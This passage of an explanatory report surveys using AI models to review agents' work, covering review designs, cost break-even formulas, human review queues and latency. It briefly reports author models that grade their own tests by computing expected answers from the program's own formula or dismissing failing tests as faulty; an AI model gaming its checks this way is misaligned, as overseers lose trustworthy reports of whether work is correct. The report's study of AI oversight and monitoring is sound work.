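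All four designs give the checker the task, the working files and the agent's changes. Two also give it the whole record of the work, including the agent's reasoning. Some designs use a *task-first* review, which starts from the task's requirements. Others use a *claim-guided* review, which also tries to disprove each of the agent's claims, such as "tested" or "done".

| Checker's starting point | Material shown | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain |
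|---|---|---|---|
| Task-first | Changes | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Task-first | Whole record | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Claim-guided | Changes | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Claim-guided | Whole record | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the checker only the changes by default. Showing it the whole record made the checker 29% to 43% more expensive on the two coding benchmarks and lowered net preference on VisualBench from 21.2 to 13.2 points. The VisualBench gap shrank to 2.2 points when they required the checker to look at the finished result on screen (23.8 with only the changes, 21.6 with the whole record).

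On Terminal-Bench, however, the designs that show the whole record did better. Part of the gap between the claim-guided designs arises because Zhang and colleagues measured the changes-only version against a higher starting point. Its final accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 63.5% with the whole record. The task-first designs started from the same point and still differ by 2.6 points. Showing only the changes is a sensible default because it costs less, but the whole record may be worth the extra cost for work that consists mostly of running commands, since many decisions in such work leave no trace in the changed files.

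### More rounds or more checkers

After a single review, a team can review the repaired work again or have several checkers examine the same version. Zhang and colleagues tried both on Terminal-Bench, using claim-guided review of the changes.

| Setting | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One checker, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two checkers, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four checkers, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
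| One checker, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One checker, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

In later rounds, the checker gets its earlier list of requirements but has to derive a new list from the task before consulting it. It then reruns the tests that failed and checks whether the repair broke anything. Most of the benefit came from the second round, which added 2.9 points, while the third and fourth rounds together added half a point.

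Multiple checkers work in separate sessions and don't see each other's findings. If any of them objects, the work goes back to the author model with all the objections in one message. Four checkers did almost as well as four rounds of checking and cost 19% less. The checkers cost about $0.14 per attempt either way, and the saving came from the author model, which resumed work once instead of several times.

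These are averages, and a second round did not help every author model. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

### A fresh session or a different model

Zhang and colleagues always ran reviews in a fresh session with a model other than the author model, so their results can't separate the effect of the fresh session from the effect of the different model. If a fresh session with the author model would give the same benefit, a team wouldn't need a second model.

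Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, kept the model the same and varied the session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. The same model then reviewed them. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 28.6%. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, mostly because it reported more faults that did not exist. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's score to show which was better. However, Song excluded one of the three same-session runs because of doubts about its records, and with that run included the fresh session would have been clearly ahead. The experiment supports opening a new session for a second review, but it doesn't establish whether the first review needs one.

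In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) then added reviewers from other developers to the same material. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer rather than from mixing models. The lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Using a different model therefore doesn't make up for weaker reviewing ability, at least when the checker mainly reads the work. The inexpensive checker in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues could also run the work, which may explain why it helped stronger models.

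The study by Zhang and colleagues has other limits. It covers about 30 tasks on each coding benchmark, so one more success across three rounds of attempts raises an author model's score by more than a percentage point. They also chose the tasks partly by how often models solved them without help, so that both gains and losses would be visible. A team whose agents already succeed at nearly everything would have less to gain.

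Gains also varied widely between author models. With task-first review of the changes, Qwen3.7-Max gained 19.0 points on Terminal-Bench and none on SWE-bench, while Kimi-K2.7-Code lost 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench and gained 17.2 on SWE-bench. The checker's output also cost four times as much per token as that of DeepSeek V4-Flash, one of the models it checked. Teams would benefit from testing a review design on their own tasks and model before adopting it.

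### Checking early instead of at the end

Completion gates and independent reviews both run after the agent has finished. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that searches for where to put checks. It examines failed runs of an existing harness, proposes changes to the harness, and keeps those that do well on a small set of long tasks. The system tried checks at many points, and every check it kept acts before the final answer.

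On AMA-Bench, a set of questions about long records of agents at work, Vestrum kept a check that compares each note with its source when the agent writes it. During development, this check found and repaired faults in 17 of the 18 notes it examined. On UltraHorizon, where an agent has to discover the hidden rules of an environment, Vestrum kept a check that tests a proposed rule against every logged observation before the agent commits to it. When Parashar and colleagues later switched that check off on new tasks, the average score fell from 70.8 to 64.1. The original harness had scored 56.5, so the check accounted for about half of the improvement.

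In two tests, checks on finished answers harmed more answers than they improved. On AMA-Bench, one check compared every answer with the original files and rewrote 82 of 120, correcting 5 wrong answers and damaging 9 good ones. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, a similar check changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse. Three of those 6 had been correct until the check replaced them with a statement that the material could not confirm an answer. The counts are small, and the models used in development, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were weak by 2026 standards. Complete LoCoMo runs with final-answer checks scored slightly higher than the version Vestrum kept (82.2% against 80.3%), though those runs also differed in other ways.

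This record fits the finding of Huang and colleagues better than it fits the gains from independent review. One difference is that the answer checks in Vestrum replaced the answer directly, while in the reviews by Zhang and colleagues, the author model received a test result and could reproduce the failure before changing its work, as it did with the COBOL program.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Parashar and colleagues also tried reviewers that ran tests on finished code, using Claude Sonnet 5 on a harder version of Terminal-Bench. On one task, such a reviewer raised the number of passed checks from at most 11 out of 15 to between 13 and 15. Across six tasks, however, the effect was within the noise, and token use was 3.2 times as high. A separate reviewer that only read the work found real bugs, but none of the benchmark's hidden checks changed from fail to pass. When the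 author model wrote and graded its own tests, it sometimes used the program's formula to calculate the expected answer, or dismissed a failing test as faulty. These trials each used only a few development tasks, so they weaken the case for independent review of very hard work but don't overturn it.

Checking less often may help. On AMA-Bench, a more cautious check examined only questions about counts and states, and kept the existing answer unless the files contradicted it. It repaired 6 answers and damaged 4. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) also checks selectively, while a coding agent is still working. It picks the decisions where a check is likely to help, has the agent propose several next actions, and ranks them. This raised DeepSeek V4-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost. Checking every step cost substantially more and did not consistently improve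 results.

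## What does model checking cost, and when is it cheaper than a person?

A team that uses a model to review work pays for the tokens the checker uses and the tokens the author model uses to make repairs. The team also pays people to deal with false alarms and the real faults that reach them, and someone bears the damage from errors the checker misses, but none of this appears on the provider's bill.

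Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). A check that reads two million tokens, counting repeated readings of the same files, and writes 100,000 would cost $20, or about 72 cents at the rates of the inexpensive checker that Zhang and colleagues used. Anthropic's own code review service costs about $15 to $25 per review.

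Some checks don't need a model. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the two dates in microseconds, while a model takes seconds and its tokens cost money. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment, and a program that only looks for the word "conflict" would clear every disclosure that contains it. For citations, *HALLMARK* (2026) puts the cost of rule-based checking tools at a fraction of a cent per entry and a single model call at a few cents. Agents that search for each reference cost two to five times as much again, without a proportional gain in accuracy.

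False alarms take up a larger share of review time when less of the work is faulty. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 pieces of work were faulty, and 10 of the checker's 25 reports were false alarms. If only 2 in 100 were faulty, the same checker would report 1.5 real faults and about 12 false ones on average, so people would spend almost nine tenths of their review time on sound work. For this reason, *HALLMARK* finds that model checks of citations are worthwhile mainly where false citations are common, or where people filter the reports afterwards.

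### The break-even rule

Suppose a person now reviews every change, at a cost of h per change. The team considers having a model check every change at a cost of v and sending a share q of them on to a person. Let p be the chance that a change contains an error that gets past human review, d the rise in that chance under the new arrangement, and D the average damage when an error escapes. The two arrangements then cost, per change:

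People review everything: h + pD

A model checks first: v + qh + (p + d)D

The second is cheaper than the first when

v + dD < (1 − q)h

The left side is the fees and damage the model adds, and the right side is the human review it saves. The share q includes false alarms, and v should include any repairs the checker causes beyond those a human reviewer would have asked for.

Suppose v is $20, h is $60 (fifty minutes of a person's time at $72 an hour), q is 0.25 and d is 0.01. For 100 changes, human review of everything costs $6,000. With model checking, the checks cost $2,000 and the 25 remaining human reviews cost $1,500, which saves $2,500. One more error escapes, so the switch saves money overall only if D is below $2,500.

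A d of 0.01 is a demanding assumption. If 20 of the 100 changes are faulty and human reviewers would miss 4 of them, the new arrangement can miss at most 5.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, makes the same comparison in minutes. If a tool cuts 18 minutes from each task but three more tasks in every hundred go out with a defect, it saves time only if each defect takes less than 600 minutes on average to deal with later. Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants did a task that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes on average and were right 60.0% of the time. GPT-4 therefore saved time overall on this task only if the firm could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

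*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes a system in which a cheap screening step decides which work an expensive model reviews. Under its formula, screening saves money when it costs less than (1 − q) times the full review. The formula leaves out the damage from missed errors, which has to be assessed separately. With the figures above, $20 is less than $45, so the switch meets the condition for both an internal dashboard and payment code, even though a missed error could do more damage in payment code.

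### Why payment code is different

Suppose an error that checking misses in payment code charges customers twice and costs $50,000 in refunds, staff time and lost business. One extra missed error per 100 changes then adds an average of $500 to the cost of each change. The switch saves $25 per change before counting that damage, so the team loses $475 per change. The switch breaks even at one extra missed error per 2,000 changes.

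A model can also be the better choice when errors are expensive, if it misses fewer of them than people do. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than the contractors McAleese and colleagues hired. If a model let through one fewer error per 100 changes than people do, d would be −0.01, and switching would save $525 on each change to the payment code. As the cost of an error rises, the decision depends more on which arrangement misses fewer errors and less on the price of either.

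The team could also keep its human reviewers and add a model check. This saves no human time, so the check has to pay for itself by preventing damage. If a check costs $20 and an error costs $50,000, the model needs to catch one error that people would have missed in every 2,500 changes, or somewhat more to cover the time people spend on its false alarms. If an error costs $500, it needs to catch one in every 25 changes. An extra check is easiest to justify on code where errors are expensive, which is also where it is hardest to justify removing the human reviewer.

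A team can also adjust q to the stakes. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, one model makes the decision and a second estimates the chance that it is right. Cases below a threshold go to people, and the threshold depends on the costs of a missed error and a human review. If a person would catch the error, a $60 review is worth buying when the chance of an error times its damage exceeds $60. That means reviewing any change with more than a 2.4% chance of being wrong if an error would do $2,500 of damage, or more than a 0.12% chance if it would do $50,000. Few checkers can estimate their own reliability that precisely, so most changes to the payment code would go to a person, and the model check would save very little.

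### What happens when the error rate is wrong

The rule depends on an estimate of how often the work is faulty, and a wrong estimate can lead to large losses. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check of 27 minutes was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

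When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer mostly followed this arithmetic. At a rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked every line in every review. Lijo then planted errors in 30% of the briefs and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. No wrong figures got through when the instructions gave the true rate. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of damage. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference.

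The experiment tested one reviewer model on planted errors, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. But errors went uncorrected only when the reviewer had not looked up a line exposing them. A team that writes an old error rate into a checker's instructions, and then changes the author model or the kind of task, could get the same result without noticing.

Lijo also found a case in which review added cost without improving the work. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, wrote briefs and Sonnet reviewed them, which cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. Sonnet checked every line and corrected nothing, because Haiku had made no mistakes. Before paying for a checker, a team should therefore also consider spending the same money on a better author model.

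### When a person still reviews every result

OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, has a cost formula for a more cautious arrangement. A model attempts the task, a person reviews the attempt, and the person does the task from scratch if the attempt isn't good enough. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, calculate the expected cost as

M + R + (1 − w)H

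M is the cost of the model's attempt, R is the cost of the human review, and H is the cost of a person doing the whole task. The term w is the share of attempts that expert graders rated better than a human professional's work. Across 220 tasks, H averaged $361 (404 minutes of work) and R averaged $86 (109 minutes).

GPT-5's attempts cost about 76 cents each, 474 times less than the professionals' work. Its win rate was 39%, so the formula gives $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. This reduces the saving from 474-fold to 1.18-fold, or to 1.63-fold if the person asks for new attempts until one is good enough. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, trying the model first cost more than doing the work by hand.

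GDPval's formula helps decide whether a model should make the first attempt when a person reviews the work, and the break-even rule helps decide whether a model can take over the review as well. Combining the two, replacing the $86 human review with a $20 model check and sending a quarter of the attempts to a person would lower the GPT-5 total from $307 to about $262, before any damage from extra errors. The saving is modest because redoing failed work accounts for $220 of the total. If the win rate were 80%, the total with human review would be $159, more than half of it for the review, and the same change would lower it to about $114. Better author models therefore make human review a larger share of the total cost and increase the incentive to replace it.

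The formula can overstate the cost of rework, and it omits the cost of serious mistakes. It assumes that a person redoes every task where the graders preferred the human version, but other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing attempts "acceptable but subpar". They also rated about 3% of the losses as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and the formula leaves out the cost of such mistakes, which is D in the break-even rule.

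The 109 minutes come from software that recorded how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it. A colleague who knows the project might be faster. Lijo, writing a year later, still uses this figure for review time, and points out that review time limits the possible gain however good the model is. With GPT-5's speed and a person reviewing everything, the work can get at most 3.56 times faster. The corresponding limit for cost is about 4.2 times cheaper.

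GPT-5 is now an old model, but newer ones still produce work that needs redoing. The research organization Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees.

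### How far falling prices help

Estimates of how fast model prices are falling differ widely. At Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, track the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost falls by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. For a given score, the decline slows over time, from 75-fold per year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses a similar approach and finds a fall of five to ten times per year.

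*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. The list price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40% per year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu's data do not establish any decline in the price per completed task, though they cover too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's result. The findings differ partly because Epoch follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. A team that keeps switching to the cheapest adequate checker will probably see its prices fall at a rate closer to Epoch's than a team that always buys the newest model will.

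The disagreement affects the decision about human review less than it seems to. The table applies one year of each decline to the check's $20 cost and leaves the other figures unchanged.

| Price of the model check | Switching pays if an escaped error costs less than |
|---|---|
| $20 (today) | $2,500 |
| $12 (after a 40% fall) | $3,300 |
| $1.54 (after a 13-fold fall) | about $4,350 |
| Free | $4,500 |

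Even if model checks were free, they would not justify removing human review from code where an error costs $50,000. Reducing missed errors would help more than lowering the price of checks. If d fell from 0.01 to 0.002 and the price stayed at $20, the limit would rise to $12,500.

Teams can also spend the savings on more checking, as Shao and colleagues did when they had a model check each of 64 proofs 64 times. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, a well-informed checker stops when further checking would cost more than the damage it is likely to prevent. The share of work released with an error therefore depends on the cost of checking and the damage from an error, and cheaper checking lowers that share. A more accurate author model shortens the checking but doesn't change the share, unless the model is so accurate that checking isn't worth the cost. The result depends on Lijo's assumption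 that each further minute of checking has the same chance of finding a remaining error, which would not hold for a checker with a blind spot.

### Does cheap model checking close the gap?

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to verify work, rather than the supply of intelligence, will limit what the economy gains from AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result is

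w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage (not GDPval's win rate), t is the time until it is known whether the result was right, and S is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but it may take years to learn whether a venture capital investment was sound, and the person who approved it remains responsible during that time. Experience makes verification faster but also raises the wage. If the wage rises faster than experience, the best experts cost more per verified result than less experienced ones.

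Agents can then do more kinds of work than people can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this difference the "measurability gap" and expect it to widen. They also expect firms to use unverified work, because a firm keeps the savings while others bear part of the damage. The break-even rule gives the same result if the firm counts only its own losses. Suppose customers bear $48,000 of the $50,000 loss from a payment error. The firm's own D is then $2,000, below the $2,500 limit, so it saves money by removing human review even though the firm and its customers lose money overall.

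Catalini and colleagues call model checking an illusory solution, even though its cost falls with the price of computing. If the checker has the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the work, more work appears to be verified while more errors accumulate unseen. Their paper assumes such shared errors without measuring them, and it doesn't estimate what verification costs in practice. The widening gap follows largely from their formula, in which computing power doesn't make a person's checking cheaper.

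In some fields, machine checking clearly saves people time. With a proof in Lean, mathematicians need to check only the theorem statement and its definitions, so an hour of their time covers far more than it did when they had to follow every step. A test of the export button saves time in a similar way on a small scale. Catalini and colleagues allow for such cases, but they reclassify a check as execution once it becomes measurable, for example as a test that passes or fails. Their definition of verification therefore includes only the checking that machines have not taken over, which is unsurprisingly still expensive.

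Their argument is stronger when applied to the total amount of work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that "review capacity does not expand because an agent fleet can produce more patches." A team that sends a quarter of its changes to people cuts human reviews by 75%. If its agents then produce four times as many changes, people do as many reviews as before. To keep the saving, q, the share of changes sent to people, has to fall in proportion to the growth in output. At a conference covered in *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026), Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer of the security company SentinelOne, described teams with so much AI work to audit "that you can't truly be accountable".

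The cases that reach people are also likely to be harder than average, because the checker handles the easy ones. If reviewing such a case costs $90 instead of $60, the limit on D in the example falls from $2,500 to $1,750. Cheap model checking can therefore close most of the gap for work with good tests and inexpensive errors. For payment code, much of the human work remains, but people read fewer routine changes and spend more time on difficult cases and on finding out how often the checker is wrong. Lower token prices do not make it cheaper to measure the checker's error rate, since someone still has to look for errors in the work it accepted.

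## Does model checking make work faster or slower?

A model check adds machine time to a task but can remove hours of waiting for a person. For an average piece of work,

elapsed time = production + rounds × (check + repair) + share escalated × human wait

Production is the time the author model takes to do the work. The human wait is the time from when a change reaches a person's queue until that person has dealt with it, including the time spent reading it.

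Suppose each change to a program waits four hours for a colleague's approval. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites median times from submission to acceptance of under four hours at Google (a 2018 study) and under 24 hours in eight large open-source projects (a 2022 study). The team switches to a model check that takes 20 minutes, about the average for Anthropic's code review service, and sends a quarter of the changes on to a person. Leaving out production time, which stays the same, the average time per change falls from 240 minutes to 20 + 0.25 × 240 = 80 minutes.

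With three rounds of checking and a 10-minute repair in each, the average rises to 3 × (20 + 10) + 60 = 150 minutes. Six rounds would raise it to 240 minutes and cancel the gain, which is one reason to cap the number of rounds. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, four checkers working in parallel did almost as well as four rounds, and they take only as long as one round.

Almost none of the changes take close to the average of 80 minutes. Three quarters are ready after 20 minutes, and the rest take 260, longer than before. Whether model checking saves time also depends on how slow the people were. If a colleague usually approves a change within 30 minutes, three rounds of model checking take about 98 minutes on average, more than three times as long as asking the colleague.

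A team that adds a model check but still has people review every change also needs 260 minutes per change, unless the model runs while the change waits for a human reviewer. This may help explain why more respondents in the LeadDev survey had seen review slow down than speed up.

Some waits can also be very long even when the typical wait is short. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) examined vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. In the most recent period, half of the merged pull requests took no more than about 1.0 day in vLLM and 0.6 days in SGLang, but the slowest tenth took at least 16.8 days in vLLM and 14.3 days in SGLang.

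### Why human queues lengthen sharply near capacity

How long people take to review a change depends heavily on how busy they are. Suppose a team of reviewers can handle 10 changes an hour and receives an average of 9.5. Changes arrive irregularly, and some take longer to review than others. In a quiet hour, the reviewers run out of work and can't start on later changes early. When a busy hour creates a backlog, the team has spare capacity to clear only half a change an hour, so a backlog of 10 changes lasts 20 hours on average.

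The simplest mathematical model of a queue assumes that changes arrive at random and that review times vary randomly around an average. If the team can handle μ changes an hour and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to finished review is

1 / (μ − λ)

In a simple queueing model, if a reviewer can handle 10 changes an hour and 9.5 arrive, the average change takes 1 / (10 − 9.5) = 2 hours from arrival to the end of review, although the review itself takes only 6 minutes on average. If half the changes go elsewhere, the average falls to 1 / (10 − 4.75) = 0.19 hours, or about 11 minutes.

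| Changes arriving per hour | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | 47.5% | 11 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours |
| 10 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

A model that takes over half the reviews therefore also speeds up the half that people still do. The calculation with a fixed four-hour wait leaves this out, so it understates the gain for a team that was close to capacity. But if the team's agents then write twice as many changes, the average time returns to two hours. Even if the number of changes stays the same, the cases left for people may be harder. If they take 9 minutes each to review instead of 6, the team can handle only 6.7 an hour, and the average rises from 11 minutes to about 31.

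*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, pull request volume was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a reviewer's comment took at least about 63 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

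For all merged pull requests together, the same measure peaked near 66 hours and then fell. The company had let more changes skip careful human review, which had not become any faster. The share of pull requests with a written human comment dropped from a peak of about 48% to 21%.

AI-written pull requests at this company also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Most of the delay came after a person had started reviewing, so a long queue can't fully explain it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but reviewers wrote about 9% more comments.

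*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in the public projects it covers, agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month. However, the agents' pull requests were also less likely to be reviewed at all, so a short time to merge may only mean that nobody checked the code.

Meta's RADAR system automatically reviews and merges low-risk code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that the median time a change spends waiting for review and in review is 35% shorter with RADAR than with human reviewers. RADAR itself may account for only part of that difference, because it handles only changes that look safe, which people might also have approved quickly. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which can't be literal because a 100% reduction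 would bring the time to zero.

### When escaped errors return to the queue

Work can take people less time on average and still wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, analyse a team in which a person reviews each AI draft, some errors get past the review, and those errors later come back to the same team as repair work. The average wait before anyone starts on a task is

ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m

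Here ρ is the share of time the team is busy, m is the average human time per task including later repairs, and c² measures how much that time varies between tasks (the variance divided by the square of the average). A few very long repairs can raise c² enough to outweigh a lower average.

For example, suppose one person receives 0.8 tasks an hour, and each takes exactly an hour by hand. The person is busy 80% of the time, and a task waits two hours on average. With AI drafts, each task needs only a 15-minute review, but one in twenty comes back and needs a 10-hour repair. The average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 45, and the person is busy only 60% of the time. Yet the average wait rises to about 5.3 hours, because every task that arrives during a 10-hour repair must wait for it to end.

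AI drafts look better when the person is close to overload, because any reduction in the workload then cuts the wait by more. When tasks arrive at 0.95 an hour, the wait is 9.5 hours by hand and about 8.8 with AI drafts.

The same thing can happen when a model does the review, because work it wrongly passes may need a long repair later. The elapsed-time formula leaves out that repair time because it only covers work up to delivery. A team that wants to know whether model checking has made it faster should count later repairs and look at its slowest cases as well as the average.

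Bartolucci and Vivo also show mathematically that it is rational for busy reviewers to check fewer drafts, and to check them less thoroughly, because each minute of review holds up everything else in the queue. Scrutiny therefore falls when the most work is arriving. They did not measure this in a workplace, but their result would predict the decline in commented reviews that He and colleagues found. This is less of a problem with model checkers, because a team can pay to run more of them at once.

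### Continuing work while a check runs

Checks inside a long task can take much longer than the steps they check. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of adding a single check to a single model answer. In the worst cases, the answer took 28.9 times as long on instruction-following tasks and cost 53.2 times as much on coding tasks. The paper compared five kinds of check, including having the same model criticize and revise its answer, taking a majority among several answers, and having two models debate. More expensive checks did not reliably improve accuracy, and some lowered it. The model that did the work had only 8 billion parameters, and one kind of check used a model with 70 billion, so these ratios may not carry over to current systems.

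Their system, also called Sherlock, runs tasks that a model has divided into steps, each using the output of earlier ones. Checking every step would multiply the overhead, but checking only the last would let early errors spread. To find out which steps most need checking, the researchers planted faults in more than 15,000 runs of over 100 different workflows. They changed a step's instructions, removed information it should have received, or replaced its output with a faulty one, then ran the remaining steps and measured how much worse the final result was.

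Faults in the last step did the most damage, since no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the next most, because a misread instruction affects everything that follows. Later steps often corrected faults in the middle steps, except in those that combined many inputs. Sherlock therefore checks the last step, then the first, and then the middle steps, starting with those that have the most inputs, until the budget runs out. Suppose a task involves interpreting a request, reading three files, combining their figures and writing a report. With a budget of three checks, Sherlock would check the report, the interpretation of the request and the combined figures, but not the file reading. For each check, a small trained model picks the type of check with the best expected balance of accuracy and cost.

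Sherlock also starts the next steps before the check finishes. Suppose a check takes 60 seconds and the next two steps take 25 seconds each. Waiting for the check before continuing takes 110 seconds in total. If the steps run during the check and the work passes, everything is done after 60 seconds. If the check changes the output, Sherlock discards the two steps and runs them again, which brings the total to 110 seconds, the same as waiting. With an 80% chance of passing, the average is 70 seconds, but the team pays for two discarded steps in a fifth of cases.

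If a check only rewords an answer, the later steps can still be used. For ordinary-language and tool-use tasks, Sherlock measures how much wording the old and new outputs share, and keeps the later steps if the outputs are similar enough. The comparison takes less than 0.05 seconds. For code and mathematics, Sherlock always starts again from the corrected step, because none of the quick measures could be used to determine whether two outputs were equivalent.

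The table gives the average time saved by running ahead, compared with making the same checks and waiting for each one.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Last step finishes | Last check finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection | Instructions that need several steps of reasoning | 51.4% sooner | 21.9% sooner |
| OMEGA | Mathematics | 53.4% sooner | 30.6% sooner |
| LiveCodeBench | Code | 62.9% sooner | 48.7% sooner |

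The last column matters more to a user who needs a checked result. Running ahead roughly halved the time in that column for code but helped much less on CoTCollection. In the slowest 1% of the mathematics tasks, it saved only about 5%. Checked work still takes longer than unchecked work, but its accuracy was 18.3% higher on average. The checks cost 26.0% less than those of a competing method that searches for a good workflow by trial and error.

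### Rechecks that change nothing

A check that doesn't change the result only adds time. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), one model wrote patches for 12 past software issues, a model from a different provider reviewed them, and the first model then decided what to change. The review didn't change whether the patch passed the hidden tests in any of the 40 runs that finished. The experiment was small and doesn't rule out improvements that the tests couldn't detect, but its result contrasts with the gains that Zhang and colleagues measured.

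Reasoning models also recheck their own work before they answer, and every recheck takes time to write. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label each step in the written reasoning of four open models on mathematics problems. Often a third or more of the steps were reflections, in which the model commented on its own reasoning. Some reflections changed the approach, while others, called *rechecks*, went back over a result the model already had. About 85% to 95% of rechecks confirmed the result. A human expert who labelled 1,000 of the reflections agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them.

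The share of reflections was highest on the easiest of the four problem sets. Long and colleagues therefore built a system that uses past experience to decide whether a recheck is worthwhile.

The system draws on about 10,000 rechecks from the model's work on older competition problems, which GPT-5 labelled as necessary (the recheck corrected an error) or unnecessary. When the model works on a new problem, a small classifier detects sentences that begin a recheck, such as "let me double-check the arithmetic". The system then uses the passage just before that sentence to find the 30 most similar past cases. If more than 80% of them were unnecessary, it inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning stating that the result needs no further checking and that the model should move on. The wording matters because, after a plain "No need to check", the model sometimes tried repeatedly to start the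 recheck.

The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, all rechecks suppressed | Accuracy, selective | Shorter reasoning, all suppressed | Shorter reasoning, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 79.56% | 81.43% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | 64.21% | 65.78% | 11.0% | 7.75% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 81.21% | 83.48% | 12.7% | 8.9% |

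Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the minority of rechecks that correct errors matter. Selective suppression kept accuracy within a point of normal, and the small accuracy gains for two of the models could be due to chance. It reduced tokens by up to 16.8%. The paper's abstract gives a maximum reduction of 20.3%, which comes from suppressing every recheck.

Making the checker's reasoning 9% shorter saves little time compared with waiting for a person. In the example with three 20-minute checks, it would save at most about 5 of the 150 minutes. It would matter more in a workflow with no people to wait for. However, the tests covered only mathematics, and an agent that skips a recheck before running a command may do damage that a later step can't repair.

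### Which checks can wait until after delivery

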